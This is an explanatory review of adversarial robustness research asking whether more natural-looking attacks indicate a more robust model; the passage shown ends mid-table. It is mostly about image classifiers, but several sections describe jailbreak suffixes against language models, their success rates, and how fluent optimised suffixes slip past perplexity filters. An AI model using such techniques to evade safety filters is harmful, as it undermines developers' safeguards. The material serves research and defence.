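# Do More Natural Attacks Mean That an AI System Has Become More Robust?

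## What makes an attack bizarre or natural, and what does robustness mean?

An adversarial attack is an input, or a way of playing a game, that someone has chosen to make an AI model fail. The best-known examples come from image recognition. An attacker takes a photograph that a program labels correctly and changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the program then mislabels it with high confidence. Similar attacks exist against programs that play the board game Go and against language models. Attacks on language models are usually jailbreaks, inputs that get the model to give help its developers trained it to refuse.

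Many of these attacks look bizarre. The change to the photograph resembles static when magnified until it is visible, and some jailbreaks end in a run of word fragments and punctuation that means nothing to a reader. But when developers harden a model and attackers try again, the attacks that still work sometimes look less strange, which some people take as a sign that the model is improving. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, supports this view with an experiment on handwritten digits. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) had trained a classifier to resist small changes to its input. Changes large enough to defeat it removed part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7, and no longer looked like random noise. The essay concludes that the hardened classifier apparently relies on the same shapes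 as people do, but cautions against calling the problem solved. Another 2024 essay, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, also treats agreement between human and machine vision as a measure of progress.

Language models seem to offer a parallel. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the attacks that still work on those two models rely on framing a request in a certain way rather than disguising its text.

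The claim to test is that when attacks on a model become more natural, the model has become more robust. Robustness has a fairly exact meaning in this field, but "natural" does not.

### How an attack on an image works

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. During training, developers measure its errors with a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. They then compute the gradient of the loss, which shows whether to raise or lower each of the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

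An attacker can do the same calculation on the pixels. For every pixel, the gradient shows whether making it slightly lighter or slightly darker would push the loss up. The attacker nudges each pixel in the harmful direction, within a limit called ε (epsilon): no pixel value may change by more than ε. The simplest attack of this type, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

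Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The function sgn keeps only the sign of the gradient, so each pixel value goes up or down by exactly ε. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step moves a pixel further than ε from its original value, the attack moves it back to that limit.

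An invented classifier shows how changes too small to see can be enough. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A common choice of ε is 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 256-level scale of brightness. Suppose that the score for "cat" is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who moves each number by 8/255, choosing the directions so that every change pushes the score the same way, shifts it by about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.017. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they show the same contrast. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), notes that most networks withstand a good deal of random noise, yet for virtually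 any image an attacker can find a tiny change that flips the answer.

### Threat models and robust accuracy

The value of ε is part of a threat model, which limits what an attacker may change, what they know about the model and how much effort they may put in. Robustness means how well a model holds up against the best attack available under those limits. Without limits, the word is meaningless, because an attacker who may change every pixel freely can replace a picture of a horse with a picture of a ship. Robustness under one threat model does not necessarily carry over to another. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that training a network against one type of pixel change may leave it exposed to a different type.

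Mądry and colleagues put the defender's problem into a formula, which most later work on images has adopted:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The set S contains every allowed change δ, such as all changes that move no pixel value by more than ε. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for a given image. 𝔼 averages this worst-case loss over images and labels from the data 𝒟. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses the parameters θ that minimize this average.

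In adversarial training, the developer attacks a batch of training images using the current model, updates the parameters so that the model labels the attacked images correctly, and repeats with the next batch. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten attack steps on each training image, and put the compute for each round of training at nine times that of an ordinary round.

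If the loss were small for every change in S, no allowed attack could succeed. In practice, nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly, so Mądry and colleagues looked for signs that projected gradient descent comes close. They started it from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence about attacks that follow gradients, but, as they acknowledge, it does not rule out a rare, much worse input that such attacks fail to find.

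The formula also assumes that the original label y stays correct whatever δ does to the picture. If an allowed change makes a horse look like a dog, the formula still counts "horse" as the right answer.

The standard measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when each one is attacked within the limits. The best classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues trained had an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, with ε at 8/255. Most networks without special training have very low robust accuracy, even when their ordinary accuracy is high.

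A measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, because a better attack might find errors that the tested attacks missed. Some defences widen this gap by distorting the gradients, so that attacks which follow gradients stall even though the weaknesses remain. Researchers call this gradient masking, and the usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for the particular defence. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe true robustness geometrically, as moving the boundary where the model changes its answer further from the data, which gradient masking does not do.

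### What changes with language models

A limit on visible change makes little sense for a chatbot. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) note that people do not normally check the text a chatbot receives, so an attacker gains little by making an attack invisible. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead, measured by how many times the attacker runs the model. The attack they studied ran two models a total of 513,000 times. They estimate that such attacks take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers, which makes computation a real obstacle and a sensible thing to measure.

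The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. A person or program judges whether each reply really gives the forbidden help, and a stricter judge yields a lower rate. The rate also describes one attack paired with one model. Jain and colleagues tested suffixes, short strings that an attacker adds to the end of a forbidden request, which a search algorithm had optimised against two small models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The suffixes succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna, 96% on Guanaco and 4% on another model, ChatGLM. ChatGLM may be more robust, but the suffixes had not been optimised against it, and an attack built for it might succeed far more often. Robust accuracy has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because testers run their attacks against the model they are scoring.

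### Perplexity, a measure of strangeness in text

The suffixes in that experiment were gibberish, and gibberish has a measurable property. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises how improbable a whole text is to the model. For a text of n tokens,

$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

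If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Replacing the last token with a strange one whose probability is 1/8,000 lowers the product to 1/64,000 and raises the perplexity to 40.

Perplexity filters catch crude nonsense very well. Jain and colleagues built one that blocks any prompt with higher perplexity than every plain request in their test set of harmful requests. At most 1% of the prompts with nonsense suffixes got through on any of the five models tested. The filter also wrongly blocked about 6% of ordinary instructions, and a version that checked the text in short stretches wrongly blocked about 9%. Using GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) also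 found very high perplexity for the suffixes and false alarms on harmless prompts in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*.

Perplexity can cause false alarms because it does not measure how much an edit changes a sentence's meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three sentences with their GPT-2 perplexities. "This film is good" scores 136.60, "This film is bad" scores 237.38, and "This film is goodd" scores 1,044.97. Reversing the meaning less than doubles the score, while a typo that any reader would ignore multiplies it more than sevenfold. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may also score high. In Google's tests, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against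 one that produces readable text.

Low perplexity also doesn't mean that a person wrote the attack or could explain why it works. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) deals with suffixes that an algorithm has optimised to read fluently. These suffixes can match the overall perplexity of ordinary prompts.

Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it, so scores from two different language models are not comparable. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) therefore scores text with an N-gram model, which works from counts of short word sequences. It limits the attacker by both this score and total computation. Fluency is then part of the threat model and determines how ordinary an attack must look to be allowed, while the target's robustness is measured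 separately.

### Three meanings of "natural"

People who call an attack natural may have any of three properties in mind.

One way an attack can be natural is by resembling ordinary data. An off-distribution input is unlike the inputs the model was trained on or normally receives. Perplexity is a rough measure of this difference, but only for text.

Another is intelligibility, which means that a person can understand how the attack works and can often repeat it in a new case without a computer's help. A nonsense suffix is not intelligible, even though anyone can paste it into a chat window, because hardly anyone could look at it and write a second one that works.

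The last is shared error, where a person given the same input would also get it wrong. This depends on people as much as on the model, so testing it requires showing the input to people.

Researchers who work on images have noticed part of this confusion. Earlier papers called the gradients of robust classifiers "interpretable" because a viewer can make out objects in them. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) uses "human-recognizable" instead, because "interpretable" suggests a model that explains its decisions, and a viewer who recognises a bird in the gradients still does not know how the classifier reached its answer.

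Four cases show how the three properties combine. The Go case is the cyclic attack, a trap that defeats programs far stronger than any human player.

| Attack | Does the input resemble ordinary data? | Can a person understand and repeat the attack? | Would a person make the same mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise added to a photograph | To the eye, yes; the added pattern itself does not | No | No |
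| A trap in Go | No; ordinary games rarely contain such positions | Yes, amateurs can learn it | No, amateurs would not fall for it |
| A nonsense suffix on a prompt | No; its perplexity is very high | No | No; the forbidden request is still plain to a reader |
| An altered image that also fools people | Often; it can look like a picture of another object | In part; a viewer sees what it now shows, but could hardly paint the change by hand | Yes |

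One column can't be inferred from another. People can fully understand the Go trap, yet it leads to strange positions and a blunder that a weak human player would avoid. Pixel noise leaves a photograph looking ordinary, but how the attack works remains opaque. Resemblance also depends on who or what compares the images, since a statistical test on the pixels may detect noise that a viewer misses.

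"The attacks have become more natural" can therefore describe three different changes. If fluent suffixes optimised by an algorithm replace gibberish ones, attacks have become more like ordinary text, though they may be no easier to understand. If attackers of a Go program stop relying on a computer search and start using a trick they can teach, attacks have become more intelligible. That could be bad for the defender, because more people can now carry them out. If attacks on an image classifier change from images that look like static to images that people also misread, the classifier's errors have become more like human ones.

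Shared error is the property most closely linked to robustness, at least for images, because the training formula keeps the label y fixed. If an allowed change makes a horse look like a dog, the formula still counts "dog" as an error, though the classifier has arguably made no mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues found such images among those that defeated their best classifier. The other two properties don't excuse a failure in this way, since a fluent jailbreak that works still obtains forbidden help, and a Go program that falls into a well-understood trap still loses the game.

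### From robustness to natural attacks, and back

One might infer how robust a model is from how natural the attacks on it look, or infer how natural the attacks will look from how robust the model is. It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these inferences for evidence for the other.

One claim is that if a model is robust, the attacks that still succeed will look natural. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave early evidence for this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They attacked ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers with the same values of ε, much larger than those used in training. The resulting images looked like noisy versions of the originals when the classifier was ordinary, but often looked like members of another class when it was adversarially trained. Researchers now say a model has perceptually aligned gradients when changing an image to raise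 the model's score for a class makes the image look like that class to people.

The other inference is that if the attacks that succeed against a model look natural, the model is robust. Someone who looks at a new set of attacks and declares progress needs this inference, and it has already misled people. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined a defence whose designers had argued for its robustness partly by pointing to its interpretable gradients, and broke it with stronger attacks. The paper calls arguments of this sort "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness", but allows that they can help build intuition.

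A calculation with invented numbers shows how the first inference can hold while the second fails. Suppose that 90% of robust models yield natural-looking attacks, and that before seeing any attacks, an observer thinks a given model is as likely to be robust as fragile. If only 5% of fragile models yield natural-looking attacks, seeing one raises the probability that the model is robust from 50% to about 95%. If 60% of fragile models yield them, the probability rises only to 60%. The second inference therefore also depends on how often fragile models yield natural-looking attacks, which experiments on robust models alone cannot measure.

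## Why do attacks on robustly trained image classifiers look like real objects?

The idea that robust models fail in more natural ways comes from experiments on image classifiers that began in 2017. Researchers used three different methods to make classifiers more robust. With each method, attacks that had looked like static began to look like real digits, animals or other objects.

### The first observations

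Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, worked with the gradient that attackers follow. They added its size to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\rVert^2$$

The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. If the gradient is small, slight changes to the pixels barely affect the loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez then attacked their classifiers, aiming each attack at a particular wrong digit. Many of the images that fooled the penalized classifier looked more like the target digit than the original digit. Counting errors would not have revealed this, so they asked people about the images.

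Eleven people each looked at 30 altered images, either handwritten digits or photographs of house numbers, without knowing the original labels. They named the two most plausible digits, in order, or answered that no digit fitted. A classifier's mistake counted as reasonable if the person listed the target digit or could not recognise any digit. For comparison, the study included an ordinary classifier and one defended by distillation, a method that other researchers had already broken.

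| Judgement of the attacked images | Ordinary classifier | Distilled classifier | Classifier with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: people chose the target | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| Handwritten digits: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| House numbers: people chose the target | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| House numbers: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

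One participant said the changes against the penalized classifier felt "more intentional". But this was a small pilot study, and the p-values for the difference in unreasonable mistakes between the ordinary and penalized classifiers were 0.07 and 0.08, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. On house numbers, attacks on the ordinary classifier already fooled people 40% of the time. The attack on handwritten digits also kept altering pixels until it succeeded or reached a cap, so it probably made larger changes against the classifier that was harder to fool.

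In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues saw the effect in adversarially trained networks. When they displayed the gradients as pictures, those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the photographed object, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. They then let attacks follow the gradients much further than in training. They measured the total change to an image by its L2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, with each value between 0 and 1. They had trained the CIFAR-10 network against changes of length up to 0.314, and they now allowed 4.7, fifteen times as much. For animal photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, they raised the limit from 1 to 40.

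An attack within the training limit changes a photograph far too little to make it look like a different animal. Recognisable animals appear only when the attack goes well beyond the range that the network learned to resist. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon* shows this transition in steps, using a picture of a bird altered to make a classifier label it a ship. As the limit on the attack's size increases, the picture made against the adversarially trained network gradually becomes recognisable as a ship, while the one made against the ordinary network still looks like a bird with noise added.

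Both methods so far act on the gradient during training, directly or through attacks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tried a method that needs no attacks at all. In randomized smoothing, a classifier f is replaced by its average over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+u)\big]$$

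Here u is random noise and σ is its typical size per pixel value. For a smoothed classifier, one can compute a distance within which no change to the image alters the answer. This guarantee means that gradient masking can't explain the classifier's robustness.

Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network with σ = 0.5 and allowed attacks of L2 length 40. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values that images for such networks usually have, a change of that length shifts each value by about a tenth of the range from black to white. The attacked images took on coherent features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network. With σ = 1.0 the attack tended to produce a single object, while with σ = 0.25 it scattered features of the object across the picture. More smoothing makes a classifier more robust but less accurate, so the attacks became more coherent as robustness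 rose. The images were still imperfect, and one optimised to be a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. Kaur and colleagues named the phenomenon perceptually aligned gradients and left its cause an open question.

Attacks on a robust classifier can look natural for some classes and not for others. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks by starting from random noise instead of a photograph and following the gradient until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%. The samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy were unrecognisable in every class. At 60%, the dog and the horse were recognisable, and at 71% the deer was too, but most classes still looked like noise. Starting from noise is a harder test, since a photograph already supplies outlines and shading that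 an attack can reshape. Even so, the results show that substantial robustness does not make every attack look natural.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues explained the contrast with an invented task simple enough to solve by hand. The classifier has to predict a label y, which is either +1 or −1, from a list of numbers called features. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is drawn at random from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

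Take 900 weak features and set η to 0.1. One of them on its own is nearly useless, because its random variation is ten times as large as its mean. Their average is far more informative, because independent variations largely cancel. The standard deviation of an average of 900 such numbers is 1/√900, or about 0.033:

$$\bar x\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(0.1\,y,\ \tfrac{1}{900}\right)$$

The mean lies three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side, so a classifier that predicts using the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

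Now an attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.2 towards the wrong answer. Each shift is only a fifth of the feature's ordinary variation, so nobody would notice it by inspecting one feature. But the shifts all point the same way, so averaging does not cancel them. The average is now centred 0.1 on the wrong side of zero instead of 0.1 on the correct side, and the classifier is right about 0.1% of the time.

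The same attack doesn't change the answers of a classifier that uses only the strong feature. It can turn a value of 1 into 0.8, but the sign stays the same. To reverse the answer, the attacker has to move that feature by more than 1, over five times as far. This classifier therefore scores 95% with or without an attack, as long as the limit is below 1.

The example yields a trade-off that holds for every classifier in this task, however clever. If ordinary accuracy is 1 − δ, then robust accuracy against shifts of 2η or more is at most

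$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p at 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. Ordinary training rewards every bit of accuracy, so it leads towards the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for one standard type of linear classifier, provided that the weak features are slightly stronger than in the example above (η of at least 4/√d, or 0.133 for 900 features). Ordinary training then gives over 99% accuracy without an attack and under 1% with one, while adversarial training gives p in both cases.

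In an image, the weak features would be faint patterns spread over many pixels, and changing hundreds of them slightly at once looks like static. Reversing a strong feature, such as the loop of a digit, makes a visible change and gives the picture the strong feature of the other class. The simplest explanation for why attacks on a robust classifier look natural is that small, invisible changes no longer produce a wrong answer, so an attack has to change a large feature.

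Results on real data are somewhat like those on the invented task. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose relation to the label fell below a certain strength. They also got a robust classifier without adversarial training, by training an ordinary one on only the pixels most strongly related to the label.

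However, this arithmetic doesn't show that people see the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues rely on a further argument for that claim. People don't react to the changes allowed in adversarial training, so a network that learns to ignore them becomes more like human vision in that respect. This is plausible, but it shows only that training removes some features people don't use, namely those that tiny changes can reverse. A feature that survives small changes may still be one that no person would use.

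Robust classifiers do differ from people in this way. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, review earlier evidence that images optimised against robust networks also affect human viewers and the visual cortex of monkeys. They then set a harsher test, using an image generator to find 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers disagreed, with one favouring "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers agreed with them about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), whereas the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

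The average had to be close to 50%, because when two classifiers disagree about a picture, at most one can match the viewer's answer. A single classifier could still have scored about 86% if it had drawn its boundaries where people do, but none of the four did better than the others. Another 17 robust classifiers, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. All these pictures lie outside the small neighbourhoods of real photographs in which adversarial training trains classifiers to give stable answers. Robust classifiers seem to share some of the features people use, enough to steer a large attack towards a recognisable object, without sharing human categories as a whole.

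### Attacks that stay among realistic images

A second explanation is geometric and does not depend on sorting features into strong and weak. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. Nearly all points in that space look like static. Realistic images vary in comparatively few ways, such as the angle of an animal's head or the lighting, so they occupy a thin, curved region called a manifold. The Earth's surface, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 dimensions.

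An attack that moves an image along the manifold of realistic images produces another realistic image, while one that moves it off the manifold produces what looks like a photograph with something alien added. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) trained a generative network to reconstruct realistic images, passed attacked images through it, and used the distance between each image and its reconstruction to estimate how far the image was from the manifold. On all three datasets, attacks on adversarially trained networks stayed closer to the manifold than attacks on ordinary networks, and training against stronger attacks brought them closer still.

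Kim and colleagues suggest that ordinary training leaves the boundary between two classes tilted. If two long, flat clouds of points lie side by side on a table, a wall between them separates them equally well whether it stands upright or leans far over, because hardly any points lie above or below the table. When the wall leans, the shortest way across it leads up into empty space. Adversarial training pushes the wall away from the points on both sides, which sets it upright, so the shortest way across leads along the table towards the other cloud. Kim and colleagues confirmed this explanation on a two-dimensional dataset, but only conjecture that it holds for real networks.

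Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proved part of this explanation as a theorem in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. At any image x on the manifold, the directions in which x can move slightly without leaving the manifold form a flat space called the tangent space. The operation $\mathbb{P}_x$ keeps the part of a change that lies in the tangent space, and $\mathbb{P}_x^{\perp}$ keeps the rest. Random noise u has an off-manifold part $u_{\text{off}}=\mathbb{P}_x^{\perp}u$.

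Let f be the classifier's score for one class. The first definition compares how much the score moves under off-manifold noise with how much it moves under all noise. A classifier is off-manifold robust to degree ρ₁ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\le\rho_1$$

The second definition asks how much of the gradient points off the manifold. The gradient is aligned with the manifold to degree ρ₂ if

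$$\frac{\lVert\nabla f(x)-\mathbb{P}_x\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}\le\rho_2$$

When both ratios are near zero, the classifier hardly reacts to off-manifold noise, and its gradient points almost entirely along the manifold. By the theorem, the two ratios become equal as the size σ of normally distributed noise shrinks to zero.

The proof needs only a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function by a straight line over a short distance. For tiny noise, the change in score is

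$$f(x+u)-f(x)\approx\nabla f(x)^{\top}u$$

Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives σ²‖∇f(x)‖², because the noise is independent in every direction and has variance σ² in each. If the noise is only off-manifold, only the off-manifold part of the gradient contributes, and the average is σ²‖$\mathbb{P}_x^{\perp}$∇f(x)‖². Dividing the second result by the first cancels σ² and leaves the ratio in the definition of alignment. For example, suppose there are just two directions, one on the manifold and one off it, and the gradient is 3 in the first and 1 in the second. Both ratios are then 1/(9 + 1), or 0.1.

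The straight-line approximation can fail for larger noise, and if the manifold is strongly curved, a large step off it may land on another part of it. The theorem therefore covers the initial direction of an attack, not the image it produces after many steps.

It also does not explain why robust training should make a classifier ignore off-manifold changes in particular. The penalties used in training treat all directions alike, but Srinivas and colleagues point out that the rest of the training objective does not. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. A classifier needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell a cat from a dog, so reducing that part lowers accuracy. Reducing the off-manifold part does not lower accuracy, because no training images lie off the manifold. A penalty on the whole gradient can therefore remove the off-manifold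 part first.

The same reasoning extends to adversarial training. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon* uses another Taylor expansion to show that, when the limit ε is small, the worst allowed change raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Training against that change is then close to training with a gradient penalty like the one Ross and Doshi-Velez used. That would explain why such different methods lead to similar pictures.

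Srinivas and colleagues checked the prediction on CIFAR-10, using an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and rebuilds them) to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space around each image. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell steadily, while sensitivity to on-manifold noise at first stayed about the same. The classifiers' gradients came to resemble those of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, but very heavy regularisation worsened both the resemblance and the accuracy. They scored the resemblance with a network-based measure rather than human judgments. They acknowledge having no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

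A gradient that lies on the manifold could still point to the wrong part of the picture. Repainting the grass behind a dog gives another realistic image, but it does not turn the dog into a cat. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the label, and a distractor, the pixels that are statistically independent of it. They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible for someone who knows exactly how likely every image is in every class. Its gradient is

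$$\nabla\log p(y{=}i\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y{=}i)-\sum_j p(y{=}j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid y{=}j)$$

In the distractor pixels, the gradient of log p(x | y) has the same value, d, for every class. The formula subtracts a weighted average of these gradients from d, and since that average is also d, the result is zero. The ideal classifier's gradient is therefore zero on the grass and nonzero only on the animal.

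To see whether trained networks come close to this, they placed a letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit, where it carried no information about the label. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the gap was much wider for an adversarially trained network. But images can't always be divided into signal and distractor. If backgrounds help to predict the label, as when a dataset mixes wildlife with pictures of deep space, no pixels may qualify as a distractor. They also present the step from "the gradient lies on the signal" to "the gradient looks meaningful to people" as a hypothesis.

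*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) still relies on this account to justify using adversarially trained networks to alter images realistically. Alignment also reduces privacy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes earlier experiments on model inversion, in which an attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct the kind of images it learned from. Models were more vulnerable when their gradients aligned better with the manifold, which suggests that those gradients carry information about real images.

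### Is the noise as meaningless as it looks?

Both explanations seem to imply that ordinary classifiers rely on patterns that mean nothing to people, while robust ones rely on patterns that people recognise. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) dispute the claim about ordinary classifiers. A fragile pattern might be an accident of the dataset, unrelated to anything visible, but it might also be a small piece of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose. The piece looks like noise when it is faint and on its own, yet it is entangled with the dog, meaning that the two normally occur together.

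To test whether networks learn fragile patterns, researchers trained a classifier that could rely only on them. They picked a new label at random for each CIFAR-10 training image, then altered the image slightly so that an existing network gave it that label. To a person, the new training set would look mislabelled, with a dog labelled "truck", for example. The recognisable content no longer predicted the label, so the classifier had to rely on the slight alterations.

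They then needed test images in which only robust patterns were useful. For each original test image, they picked another at random and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of the original. Any pattern that network did not use should then be unrelated to the correct label.

The classifier scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on these images, depending on how robust the network used to make them was. If fragile patterns were accidents of the data, it should have scored 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 46.8%, so it kept roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11.1%, it scored between 24.3% and 31.4%.

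Recognisable content that leaked into the altered training set might have produced this result. To control for this, Springer and colleagues replaced the random labels with a fixed scheme in which every dog, for example, received the same wrong label. Any robust pattern the classifier learned would now lead it to a wrong answer, so without entanglement it should have scored below chance. It scored 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10 and 21.8% to 24.4% on the ImageNet classes. The CIFAR-10 scores are only slightly above guessing, but they are hard to explain unless some fragile patterns belong to the same objects as the robust ones. The experiment does not rule out that other fragile patterns are accidents.

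Attacks that carry over from one network to another support the same explanation. Springer and colleagues computed attacks against a slightly robust classifier and tried them on ordinary networks of other designs. These attacks produced a chosen wrong label far more often than attacks computed against an ordinary classifier did. The ordinary networks evidently responded to the patterns that the slightly robust one had learned.

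The objection leaves the reasoning about strong and weak features largely intact. An attacker can still add or erase a small piece of a dog with a small change to the image, so a classifier that depends on many such pieces is still fragile. But the static that turns a cat into a "dog" may consist of fragments of real dog patterns, too faint and scattered for a viewer to recognise, so it does not prove that the classifier has learned nothing about dogs. The difference between a bizarre attack and a natural one may often be how much of the object the attacker has to draw.

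## Does an attack that looks like a real object prove that a classifier is robust?

Most of the experiments described so far started with a robust classifier and then looked at the attacks on it. Inferring that a classifier is robust because attacks on it look natural requires different evidence. One way to get it is to give a network aligned gradients without robust training, then measure how well it withstands attack.

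### Training networks to have aligned gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers this way without ever showing them an attacked image. They added a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{C}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\,g_t(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here f_t is the network's score for class t, C is the number of classes, and g_t(x) is a target direction in which changing the image x would make it look like class t. The cosine is 1 when two directions agree and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores the gradient's length, so the new term does not directly reward small gradients, which would make the network harder to attack for a reason other than their direction.

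Nobody has a list of correct target directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried several approximations. The simplest picks a representative of class t, such as the average of all its training images, and points from x towards it. A more principled version uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and thereby estimates in which direction an image becomes more probable. By Bayes' rule,

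$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

If the class is "horse", the first term on the right is the direction that makes x a more probable picture of a horse, and the second is the direction that makes x a more probable picture, whatever it shows. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the direction that makes x more horse-like.

They first tried the idea on points along a straight line in a plane, with clusters from two classes alternating along the line. An ordinary network and one trained towards nearest neighbours both classified every test point correctly. An attack too short to move a point into the other class reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0% and the other network's to 75.5%. The ordinary network's boundary ran very close to the line of data, so a short step off the line could cross it.

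On CIFAR-10, they compared ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The last two columns show robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network and training | Accuracy without attack | Changes of L2 length up to 0.5 | Changes of up to 8/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, directions from class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
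| ResNet-18, directions from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
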